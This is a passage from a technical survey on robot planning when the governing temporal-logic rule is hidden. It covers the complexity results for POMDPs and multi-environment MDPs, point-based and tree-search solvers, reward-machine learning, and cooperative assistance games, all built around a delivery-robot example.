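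Even if the robot is limited to finite memory, whether it can reach a given probability of success, such as 0.7, is undecidable. For a robot that receives no observations and whose run must end after finitely many steps, no algorithm can always tell whether the best chance of success is at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Switching from LTL to LTLf therefore leaves planning in POMDPs undecidable unless the number of steps is also limited. With such a limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, a classical result that *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially in the input size, but the hardest ones probably take exponential time.

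### Why a fixed rule is easier

Nothing the robot does changes the rule, so its uncertainty about the rule doesn't build up with every step, as uncertainty about position can when a robot moves through a dark building. We can measure uncertainty about the rule by the entropy of the belief, $-\sum_i \beta(i)\log_2\beta(i)$, which is 0 bits when the robot is certain and 1 bit when A and B are equally likely. With A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If the robot asks a recipient who is right 90% of the time, the entropy after the answer averages 0.43 bits.

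A single answer can still leave the robot less certain. If A has probability 0.9 and the recipient says "B", the probabilities become equal. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, write that belief entropy never increases when the hidden environment is fixed, but this holds only on average. In their example, a card player gives two decks probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and one surprising draw changes these to 2/5 and 3/5.

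Once evidence rules out a candidate rule, no later evidence can bring it back, so the set of possible rules never grows. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) calls this "monotonic information gain". An algorithm can therefore solve the problem for small sets of candidate rules first and use those solutions for larger sets.

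Having few candidates also helps. In *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) improved the finite-memory algorithm so that its running time is exponential only in the largest number of states the agent considers possible at once. If the rule is hidden but the labels are visible, that number is at most the number of candidates, which is three in the delivery example.

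### How the automaton can give the rule away

Most of the relevant theorems concern multi-environment MDPs, where the possible environments have different transitions but usually the same objective. With a hidden rule, only the objective differs.

The obvious translation reveals the rule to the robot. It pairs the building with A's automaton in environment A and with B's automaton in environment B, and counts an accepting state as success in both. After one step, the robot observes either "in the corridor, desk not yet visited" or "in the corridor, open", and each of these states exists in only one environment. If A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, the planner would report a value of 0.965, which is what a robot that knew the rule would achieve. Without evidence, the true value is 0.65. Giving the two automata the same state names would only delay the problem until the first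 event that they treat differently.

To avoid the leak, every environment must track all the automata. The visible state is then $(s, q_1, \dots, q_n)$, with the same transitions, whichever rule is true. The evidence $o$ also becomes part of the visible state, with a probability that depends on the environment. When the episode ends, environment $i$ sends the robot to a winning state $W$ if automaton $i$ accepts and to a losing state $L$ otherwise. The objective "reach $W$" is therefore the same in every environment, and the robot learns whether it won only after its last decision.

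This construction is an inference, but Bordais and Raskin's card game has the same form. The deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player can draw as often as they like before guessing which card is duplicated. The guess "card 1" leads to $W$ in one environment and to $L$ in the other.

The translation has two limits. The theorems concern the probability of reaching $W$, so they leave out the 0.05 penalty for the detour. Also, a theorem about one shared objective doesn't directly cover candidate formulas that only an infinite run can settle, because an infinite run has no last step at which to move to $W$ or $L$.

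### Certain success and almost certain success

An objective is almost-sure if one policy achieves it with probability 1 in every environment. It is limit-sure if, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy achieves it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every environment. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two more card games. In the first, a card is missing from a standard deck, and the player draws random cards, returning each to the deck, until 51 different cards have turned up, which identifies the missing one. In the second, the deck contains an extra copy of one card. The player can guess the card that has turned up most often, and the guess becomes more reliable with more draws but is never certain.

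The same distinction applies when the delivery robot chooses between A and B. If the recipient always tells the truth, the robot is certain to succeed after asking one question. If each answer is independently right with probability 0.9, following the majority answer succeeds under either rule with probability 0.972 after three questions and 0.991 after five. Asking more questions can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like, but never exactly to 1.

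Suilen and colleagues prove that deciding whether an almost-sure policy exists is PSPACE-complete for Rabin objectives, a class that includes every parity objective. The algorithm analyses the parts of the model where the agent can't rule out any more environments, and calls itself on the smaller set when a transition does rule one out. Whether an almost-sure policy exists depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, so a recipient who is right 99% of the time is no more useful for almost-sure success than one who is right 60% of the time.

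Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove that the limit-sure question is also PSPACE-complete for parity objectives. In general POMDPs, it is undecidable even if the agent only has to reach a target state. For a fixed number of environments, both the almost-sure and the limit-sure questions take polynomial time. This is encouraging for a robot with three candidate rules, provided that the joint automaton is small. These bounds are in terms of the size of the whole model, which can itself be exponential in the number of formulas.

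### Every candidate or the average

Bordais and Raskin call success in the worst environment the universal semantics, and average success under a prior the prior semantics. They show that the two agree on whether a value of 1 is achievable if the prior gives every environment a positive probability, because an average can't be close to 1 if any of its parts is far below 1. Suppose the prior gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3, and a policy fails with an average probability of 0.003. Even if every failure happens under B, the probability of failure under B is only $0.003/0.3 = 0.01$.

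When success isn't nearly certain, the best behaviour can depend on which of the two semantics is used. In the earlier delivery robot example, if A has probability 0.7 and there is no evidence, always going via the desk gives the best average result, but tossing a coin gives the best worst-case result.

This difference explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) write that multi-environment MDPs are not a special case of POMDPs, because an adversary picks the environment and the agent may need to randomise. Bordais and Raskin treat multi-environment MDPs with a prior over environments as a special case of POMDPs. The delivery problem has a prior, so it is a POMDP and the robot never needs to randomise.

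Bordais and Raskin also give an algorithm that approximates the average value to any chosen precision. It removes an environment from the belief when the evidence rules it out, or when its probability is so small that removing it hardly changes the value. They prove that moving a probability of $x$ from some environments to others changes the value by at most $x$. If B has probability 0.01, for example, treating it as impossible changes the robot's value by at most 0.01.

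The algorithm runs in polynomial space if the input probabilities are in unary notation, and in exponential space otherwise. Unary notation makes very small probabilities long to write down. The algorithm also works for the worst case, because the worst-case value equals the lowest average value over all priors. In the delivery example, both values were 0.475. The 2025 algorithm for the worst case needed doubly exponential space.

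In the paper's other main result, Bordais and Raskin extend these methods beyond hidden environments by turning any POMDP whose belief entropy never increases into a multi-environment MDP with a prior, although the new model may be exponentially larger. This supports the view that the mathematics is easier because the rule is fixed. If the labels are also hidden from the robot, it may lose this advantage, because it can become less sure of which labels have held.

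### A fixed number of steps

Brice and colleagues study the highest reward that an agent can guarantee in the worst environment when the number of steps is limited and the agent may also be unsure of the state. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, the same as for an ordinary POMDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* had already shown that environments with different reward functions are equivalent to environments with different transitions or different starting states. The result therefore covers environments with different objectives, and it applies directly to hidden formulas once the automata are part of the state.

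Brice and colleagues prove that an agent facing $n$ environments never needs to randomise over more than $n$ deterministic policies. For A and B, tossing a coin between two routes is therefore enough, and a robot with 25 candidate formulas would need at most 25 plans. They also report that a practical version of their algorithm was much faster on standard benchmarks than the only earlier method.

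Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, identify some easier cases. Their definition gives each environment its own reward function, so it covers hidden formulas too. If all transitions and observations are deterministic, the problem is NP-complete, so whenever a good enough policy exists, there is a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An example is a delivery robot that never slips and whose recipient always tells it the truth. If the environments differ only in what the agent observes, the problem is PSPACE-complete again. Restricting the agent to policies with little memory makes many POMDP problems NP-complete, but the multi-environment versions are harder, presumably because the agent has to fine-tune the probabilities of its random choices.

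| | Question | Difficulty | Can the objective differ between environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suilen and colleagues | Can one policy succeed with probability 1 in every environment? | PSPACE-complete | No |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025 | Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1 in every environment? | PSPACE-complete | No |
| Bordais and Raskin | Roughly what probability of success is achievable, on average or in the worst case? | Polynomial space with unary probabilities, otherwise exponential space | No |
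| Brice and colleagues | What reward can the agent guarantee in a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Bovy and colleagues | The same, with deterministic transitions and observations | NP-complete | Yes |

Keeping the environment fixed therefore matters most when the run has no time limit. With a limit, maximising the average reward is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs as well, according to Suilen and colleagues. Hidden rules could still be easier to plan for than hidden environments in general, since evidence about the rule doesn't move the robot, but none of these theorems proves this.

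### Planning at selected beliefs

Exact methods compute the value function for every possible belief, including many that the robot will never hold. Point-based value iteration computes the best vector only at a selected set of beliefs. Bouton and colleagues used SARSOP, a point-based solver, on the product of a POMDP and the automaton for one known LTL formula. SARSOP starts from the initial belief and searches the beliefs the agent could reach by acting close to optimally. It keeps upper and lower bounds on the value, which in the product are bounds on the probability of satisfying the formula, apart from the problem with infinite runs described earlier.

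One test used RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a rover explores a grid containing rocks of unknown quality. The rover's sensor becomes less reliable with distance. The formula required the rover to collect a good rock, reach the exit and never pick up a bad rock. On a 7-by-7 grid with 12,545 states, SARSOP took 87 seconds to find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.979, and showed that no policy could raise that probability by more than 0.001.

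In another test, a drone had to cross a 7-by-7 grid without being directly above a ground agent that it could see only from nearby. This model has just 2,402 states, but SARSOP ran for three and a half hours and reached its memory limit before achieving the required precision. Bouton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the drone's belief, which spreads over all the places it can't see.

RockSample is a better guide to planning with hidden rules than the drone problem, because the rover's movement doesn't change which rocks are good. The larger version has eight rocks, so there are 256 possible combinations of good and bad at the start. In the drone problem, the ground agent has at most 49 possible positions, but it keeps moving, so the drone's information goes out of date. The comparison suggests that a solver can handle quite a long list of candidate formulas if the labels are visible,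 though RockSample's structure helps because the rover can check each rock separately.

In both tests, the formula was known and the labels were hidden. To handle a hidden rule, the planner would have to add an automaton for every candidate, the hidden index, a reward that depends on the index, and the likelihood of each piece of evidence. SARSOP could then run unchanged. Bouton and colleagues expect the solver to do better when the automaton state is visible, as it always is for the delivery robot.

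### Searching forward from the current belief

SARSOP computes a policy before the robot moves. A tree search plans during the run, and only for the belief that the robot currently holds. In Liu, Rosen and colleagues' *Leveraging Temporal Structure in Task Specifications for POMDP Planning*, the search method is LTL-POMCP. It draws a possible state from the current belief, simulates a run from there, and records how well each action did. After many simulations, it has an estimate $\hat{Q}(h,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ after each history $h$. To choose the next action to simulate, it picks the one with the highest score:

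$$\hat{Q}(h,a)+w_1\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}+w_2\,\frac{N(h,a,e)}{N(h,a)}$$

$N(h)$ counts how often the simulations have reached $h$, and $N(h,a)$ counts how often they then took $a$. The middle term is standard in this kind of search and favours actions that the simulations have rarely taken. Liu and colleagues added the last term. For each automaton state, their method finds a preferred transition $e$ that leads towards satisfying the formula, and $N(h,a,e)$ counts how often taking $a$ caused $e$. Under rule A, the preferred first transition is from "desk not yet visited" to "desk visited", so actions that take the robot to the desk get a bonus.

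In RockSample, LTL-POMCP succeeded in 100% of runs on a 5-by-5 grid with 5 rocks, 99% on a 7-by-7 grid with 7, and 96% on a 9-by-9 grid with 9. The largest problem took about two hours. SARSOP succeeded in every run on the two smaller problems but had found no policy for the largest after 24 hours. Liu and colleagues also compared the bonus with hand-written advice for the search. Advice designed for collecting good rocks worked about as well as the bonus on that task. When the formula instead required a bad rock and forbade good ones, the same advice did worse than no advice. The bonus adjusted automatically because it came from the new automaton.

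LTL-POMCP also assumes a known formula. With a hidden rule, each simulation would draw a candidate rule from the belief, score the run with that candidate's automaton, and let later actions depend on the simulated evidence. The belief over rules is small enough to compute exactly. Liu and colleagues approximate their belief with a sample of possible states, and such a sample could lose an unlikely rule by chance.

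The bonus would need more thought, because it rewards progress through an automaton but not gathering information. A phone call to the recipient doesn't advance any automaton, so its bonus is always zero. Suppose we multiply the delivery payoffs by 100 to match the rewards in the experiments, and set the bonus weight to 100, the largest tested. With A at 0.7, heading straight for the desk is worth 65 and earns an average bonus of 70. The total of 135 exceeds the payoff of any plan, so the search would spend most of its simulations on going to the desk, even if calling first were better. Unlike the term for rarely tried actions, this bonus doesn't fade as the search continues. A planner for hidden rules should probably reduce it over time or add a bonus for informative actions. This is an inference from the formula, since Liu and colleagues tested only known rules.

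### Training a policy that receives a belief

Neither SARSOP nor LTL-POMCP can plan without a model of the world. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network by trial and error, and the network can take camera images as input. Li and colleagues used it for robots with a known reward machine and uncertain labels. At each step, one module estimates which state the machine is in, and the policy network receives this estimate together with the history. They compared three ways of making the estimate:

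- *Naive* rounds each uncertain label to true or false and runs the machine on the result.
- *Independent Belief Updating* keeps probabilities, but treats every uncertain label as a separate chance event.
- *Temporal Dependency Modelling* predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network trained on runs where the true state is known.

Treating the labels as independent can make the agent's probability estimates badly wrong. Suppose a mining robot digs at a spot that has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it digs there again, Independent Belief Updating raises the probability that it has found gold to 0.51, and further digging raises it more. The spot either contains gold or it doesn't, so the probability should stay at 0.3. In a simulated kitchen, an agent using this method often stayed outside in the foyer while its estimate that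 the chores were done kept rising. An agent using Naive learned to drive through red lights in reverse, because its camera faced forwards and it never saw the light.

Temporal Dependency Modelling did well in all four test environments, learning about as quickly as an agent with the true labels. In the three environments with images or other complex sensor data, its estimator first trained on 2,000 labelled runs. A recurrent network without the reward machine made little progress.

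A robot can make the same mistake about independence with a hidden rule. Suppose it gives rule A a probability of 0.7 and goes to the desk. If it treats each visit as an independent 0.7 chance of satisfying the rule, a second visit raises its confidence to 0.91, although repeating the visit doesn't make A more probable. Li and colleagues mention a method by Hatanaka and colleagues that updates a belief over LTL formulas by Independent Belief Updating, but only at certain intervals.

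To adapt their approach to a hidden rule, the designer would draw a rule from the prior for each training run and give the policy the states of all the automata and the belief over rules. If the labels are visible and the likelihoods are known, Bayes' rule gives the belief exactly, so no network has to learn it. Otherwise, an estimator like Temporal Dependency Modelling would need training runs that record which rule was true. Recording the true rule is easy in a simulator but may be difficult with real users.

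Prob-IRM, the system in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, comes closer to the problem of a hidden rule because it must also learn the reward machine. It collects runs with uncertain labels and records whether each one reached the goal, failed permanently or was still incomplete. A logic-based learning program then looks for a short machine that explains these runs, giving more weight to runs with less uncertain labels. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to act using the current machine. If a new run doesn't seem to fit that machine, the system learns another one.

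Prob-IRM performed about as well as systems with hand-written reward machines, and better than a recurrent network without one. However, like the method of Rens and colleagues, it works with one machine at a time, and its belief covers only that machine's states. To hedge between A and B, it would need to keep several machines and a probability for each. It also learns from the outcomes of many runs, so it wouldn't help a robot with a single package.

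### Learning the state from reward alone

A possible alternative to using automata is to train a recurrent network to learn from rewards what it needs to remember. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) introduces a testbed to measure how often this works. Each task is a hidden automaton that reads a sequence of symbols. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the environment picks the others at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

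Allchin measured the agent's success rate as a fraction of the best achievable rate. Allchin also measured how accurately a linear classifier can read the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity, compared with always guessing the most common state. The networks were small, with about 63,000 parameters, but the same kind of recurrent network predicted the true states perfectly when Allchin trained it on them directly. Any failure to learn the states from reward is therefore not due to a lack of capacity.

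In the parity task, the agent has to finish with an even number of 1s. With a basic training algorithm, A2C, the network scored 0.66, about the same as random play (0.67), and the classifier did no better than guessing. Five times as much training made no difference. With a stronger algorithm, PPO, the network scored about 0.8, and the classifier's accuracy was 13 to 20 percentage points above guessing. If the network had represented the state perfectly, the classifier would have been about 46 points above guessing. In a related family of tasks, the agent has to track the remainder when a binary number is divided by $k$. At $k = 11$, the network trained with PPO recovered only about a third as much of the state as a network that also trained on the true states.

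Permutation automata were especially difficult. In these, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so an agent that loses track of the state can never recover. The networks failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of the 103 such automata that Allchin held back for testing.

This warning sign doesn't apply to LTLf rules. In rule A's automaton, reading $b$ leads to "desk visited" from both "desk not yet visited" and "desk visited", so the symbol merges two states. More generally, LTLf can't express "even or odd" counting, so the only LTLf formulas with permutation automata are those that every trace satisfies or no trace satisfies. The warning is relevant to reward machines, which can count this way. Allchin also found that networks could fail on other kinds of automata, so an LTLf rule isn't automatically safe.

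Allchin notes that the symbols the agent has seen determine the testbed's hidden state exactly, so the agent doesn't have to track a belief. If the rule were hidden, a network would have to learn to track both the progress of every automaton and a belief about which one counts, all from a reward at the end of the run. That seems harder than the tasks these networks already struggled with. A designer who knows the candidate formulas can avoid this difficulty by computing the automaton states and giving them to the network.

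If the designer doesn't know the formulas, frequent evidence about the state may partly make up for that. In the task with $k = 5$, Allchin added a signal that revealed the automaton's state on 10% of steps and was random on the others. When the signal was always random, the classifier scored 14 percentage points above guessing. The occasional true signals raised this to 38 points, and to 47 when the network also had to predict the signal before seeing it.

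## In what sense is this an assistance game?

The delivery robot gets much of its evidence from people, whether a recipient who answers the phone, a teacher who judges a run, or a courier on her way to the desk. The POMDP treats these people as part of the environment. Each of their actions has a known probability under each rule, and the planner uses these probabilities as it would use a sensor's error rate. But a recipient who wants her package delivered correctly has a reason to help the robot work out the rule, and the best way to help depends on how the robot will react. An assistance game accounts for this by modeling her as a second player.

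Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). It has world states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}^H$ for the human and $\mathcal{A}^R$ for the robot, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ and a discount factor. The starting state and $\theta$ are drawn from the prior, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. There is no bonus for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the robot learns only when this increases the reward they share.

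Hadfield-Menell explained the motivation in an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast. While AI systems stayed in the lab, researchers could reasonably use ad hoc methods to get the behaviour they wanted, but in the real world the details often have to be right on the first attempt. The delivery robot has only one package, so it has to deliver it correctly the first time.

### Putting a formula in place of the reward parameter

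To put a temporal rule into this game, let $\theta$ be the index $i$ of the true formula. The reward function then doesn't fit the definition, because in the definition $R$ depends only on the current state and actions, while rule A rewards a history. As in the POMDP, this can be fixed by adding the state of every candidate's automaton to the shared state, giving $(s, q_1, \dots, q_n)$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider temporal formulas, so this step and its consequences are inferences from their definitions.

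Both players therefore have to know what has happened so far, as well as where everything is now. In CIRL the only private information is the human's knowledge of $\theta$. If the recipient was out of the building when the robot stopped at the desk, the robot knows something about the automata that she doesn't, and the game becomes a general decentralised POMDP. Solving these is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

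The human's policy also depends on the automata, so we write it as $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \mathbf{q}, i)$. The recipient's response when the robot reaches her door, like the approvals described earlier, depends on whether the robot has been to the desk. If she is trying to teach, she may also need to keep track of rules that she knows to be false. Suppose C is true and the robot is unsure between A and C. Telling the robot that the desk doesn't matter saves a detour only if it hasn't already been there, and only A's automaton records whether it has.

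Both players receive the payoff, but the robot can't use it to work out the specification, because the robot's policy in CIRL depends only on past states and actions.

### From two players to one

If the designer fixes the human's policy, only the robot has decisions left to make. The human's action becomes an observation with likelihood $\pi_H$, and finding the robot's best response means solving a single-agent POMDP. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, calls this an assistance POMDP and credits the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. When $\theta$ is a formula, this is the hidden-formula POMDP, except that the human's action can change the world as well as provide evidence, so $s'$ also depends on $a^H$. If the human opens a door, the robot learns nothing more about the formula from the door's position than it already learned from her action.

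Fixing the human's policy removes her reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this point to distinguish their game from the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, in which the human is part of the environment. The designer supplies the likelihood $Z$ in the POMDP, but in the game it has to be found by solving the game, because the human chooses her policy with the robot's reaction in mind.

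The full game also reduces to a POMDP, though a larger one. Its decisions are made by a coordinator who sees what both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a complete instruction of the form "if the rule is A, do this; if it is B, do that". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this POMDP needs only $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. They also prove that, in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, and the human's depends only on those and $\theta$. Both results hold for formulas once $\mathcal{S}$ includes the automata.

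The number of possible instructions grows exponentially with the number of candidate rules. If the human can do two things, three candidate rules give $2^3 = 8$ possible instructions at each step, and 25 give about 34 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2018) removes this exponential factor by having the planner work out the human's best action separately for each value of $\theta$, which is possible because she knows everything. The update also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational. It should work for formulas too, but it doesn't shrink the joint automaton.

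### Learning and acting in one process

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with reward learning, a more common design in which one module infers what people want and another acts on the result. An assistant does both in a single plan, which can take into account that the assistant will have more information later. (Rohin Shah is not the Shah who studied planning with uncertain specifications.)

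On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A system with separate modules can't express this plan, because asking is not an action available to the baking module.

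For a temporal rule, a step counts as crust, meaning it is safe to take before asking, if every candidate's automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards. If the candidates are A and B, the robot can collect the package and carry it to the point where the two routes separate before it asks. Extending the crust example to formulas is an inference, and it ignores costs.

The paper also describes a two-phase assistance game, where all communication happens before the robot acts, as equivalent to reward learning. An assistant that plans its questions and actions together can therefore copy any two-phase strategy, so it can't do worse if it solves its problem exactly. The two-phase version is easier to solve, though, because the robot plans with a fixed belief once the questions are over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot should then maximise reward for the mean $\theta$.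 Formulas have no mean, so for a hidden rule the robot uses the minimum-regret criterion instead.

Even in two phases, the human shouldn't simply do the task as well as she can. In an example from the same paper, a human makes two office items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$. When $\theta = 0.49$, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she does that here, the robot learns only that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 1.00, so she loses 0.02 on them and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and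 51/92.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid world with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A robot that learned from demonstrations designed to teach lost less reward than one that learned from optimal demonstrations. The optimal demonstrator went straight to the best location and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator also visited other good locations. Their method for generating teaching demonstrations assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features of single states. For a hidden rule, the features would have to describe whole runs, such as which candidate rules the run satisfied.

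### What a walk to the desk means

Suppose the rule is either A or C, and A has probability 0.7. The robot watches a courier make one delivery, then makes 20 deliveries of its own without seeing its scores. If the courier ignores the robot, she is the noisily rational courier from before. Then, with $\lambda = 5$, seeing her at the desk raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.84.

Suppose she knows the robot is watching and cares about its 20 deliveries as much as her own. Under C, if she visited the desk, the robot would make 20 unnecessary detours, for a total loss of 1. Going directly is now better by 1.05 instead of 0.05, so the probability that she visits the desk falls from 0.44 to 0.005. Under A, she is almost certain to visit it, because otherwise the robot would fail 20 times. The same walk now raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.998.

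If she can show the robot two deliveries, she can teach it that the rule is C, which an expert's demonstrations never would. An expert following C goes straight to the recipient both times, which fits B equally well. A teacher takes the detour once and goes directly once. B rules out the detour and A rules out the direct run, so only C remains.

In these cases the courier has a delivery to make, so her route has a meaning of its own. A recipient who is waiting for the package has no such reason to walk to the desk. Suppose the rule is A or B, with A at 0.7 again, and her walk would take 0.05 from the shared payoff. (The label $b$ refers to the robot, so her own visit doesn't affect either rule.) She and the robot could agree on a code:

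| | A is true | B is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gets no signal and goes via the desk | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| She walks to the desk only under A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.93 |
| She walks to the desk only under B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| She walks only under A, but the robot thinks walking means B | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The best code is the perverse one, in which her walking to the desk means "stay away from the desk". B is the less likely rule, so she walks less often under this code. If she and the robot use different codes, they do far worse than if the robot had ignored her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. They leave the question of how two independent players would coordinate this way to future work.

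### How the players could come to understand each other

Two papers from 2026 address this question. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, derive a shared understanding by reasoning in four steps:

1. A human acting alone does what is best for the task, with some noise.
2. A naive robot interprets her actions on that assumption and responds, also with some noise.
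3. A teaching human chooses the action that works out best given how the naive robot would respond.
4. The robot that the designer actually deploys interprets her as the teaching human.

Their example is a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and the robot's prior probability for it is $b$. She places her block at the side, which is the only correct move for the wide shape and one of two correct moves for the tall shape, so the naive robot's belief in the wide shape rises to $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ is 0.2, that belief is only 1/3, and the robot places its block on top. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have concluded that she wanted the tall shape and finished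 it. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help.

The teaching human breaks the tie by placing her block on top when she wants the tall shape, because the naive robot is then less likely to respond wrongly. A block at the side therefore means she wants the wide shape, and the deployed robot's belief in that shape rises to 1.

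Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signals and using them carries no penalty. The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. But when $b$ is below 1/3, the advantage of one signal over another shrinks exponentially as the naive robot becomes less noisy, so the human has to be exponentially more precise in choosing between them. They tested this reasoning on the block example with simulated players.

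The theorem holds separately at each state, so it carries over to formulas once the state includes the automata, but its conditions may be harder to meet. In the block example, the human can signal without hindering the task because the tall shape doesn't require its blocks in any particular order. A rule such as "place the side block before the top block" would remove the choice she uses as a signal. The method also can't produce a code for the waiting recipient. Acting alone, she would stay where she is under both rules, so the naive robot would learn nothing from a walk and she would have no reason to take one.

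Players who can't work out a code by reasoning might learn one by repetition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many short rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward that the assistant can see. The preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed in advance.

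They compare the players' total reward over $T$ rounds with $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their algorithms' shortfall from this target grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, which improves to about $T^{1/2}$ if the players share a mapping from sequences of human actions to assistant policies beforehand. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall per round would be around 0.1 without the shared mapping and 0.01 with it. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above $1 - 1/e$ unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

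We can apply this to temporal rules by treating each delivery as one round and each complete route as one action. The number of possible plans then grows very quickly with the length of the run. The guarantee is also weak for small problems. If A applies on 70% of mornings and B on the rest, and we ignore all costs, the best code earns 1 per delivery, so the guarantee approaches 0.63. A robot that ignores the recipient and always goes via the desk earns 0.7. The algorithms may do better than their guarantee, and with two rules we could compare all 16 pairs of policies directly.

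### An assistance game with $10^{400}$ goals

These examples are tiny, and the assistance games that researchers had solved before 2025 were also small, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human builds a house in an 11-by-10-by-10 grid, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The reward is +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect change.

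They first fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The best version built about 7% of the house. They suggest this was because PPO had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the house and the human's next action, then uses these predictions to search ahead. Its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human model's actions from about 200 to 158. The design partly resembles reward learning because the network learns to predict goals as a separate task, but the search still plans over what the human might do next.

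In a study with real players, participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than when they built alone. Some were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

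That success may not carry over to temporal rules. In this game, the goal is a finished house, and the build order doesn't matter. Players receive reward at every step and can undo a misplaced block in a few actions. The delivery robot can't undo a visit to the desk, and it receives all its reward at the end. Adding automata to the state would make the search well defined, but there would still be far less feedback to guide it.

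### People who don't play their part

All these results depend on a model of the human, and real people may not behave as it predicts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that designers can't program both players to follow a joint policy. In their experiments, a human teaching the robot did best when it assumed that she was moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from her if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same perfect demonstration.

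Laidlaw and colleagues reply by fitting the model to data from 18 building sessions by five people. Models that assumed near-optimal building predicted people's actions poorly and finished almost the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but finished at most 41% in that time. A model combining imitation and planning came close on both measures, and the assistant in the human study used this model. That study is the best evidence that the approach can work with real people, though it covers only one kind of task.

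They also found that a model with memory predicted people better than one that used only the current state and goal. They had assumed the simpler form for convenience, citing CIRL for the claim that an optimal human policy can have it. But the CIRL result also lets the policy depend on the robot's belief, which a teacher needs because the recipient should stop signalling once the robot has understood.

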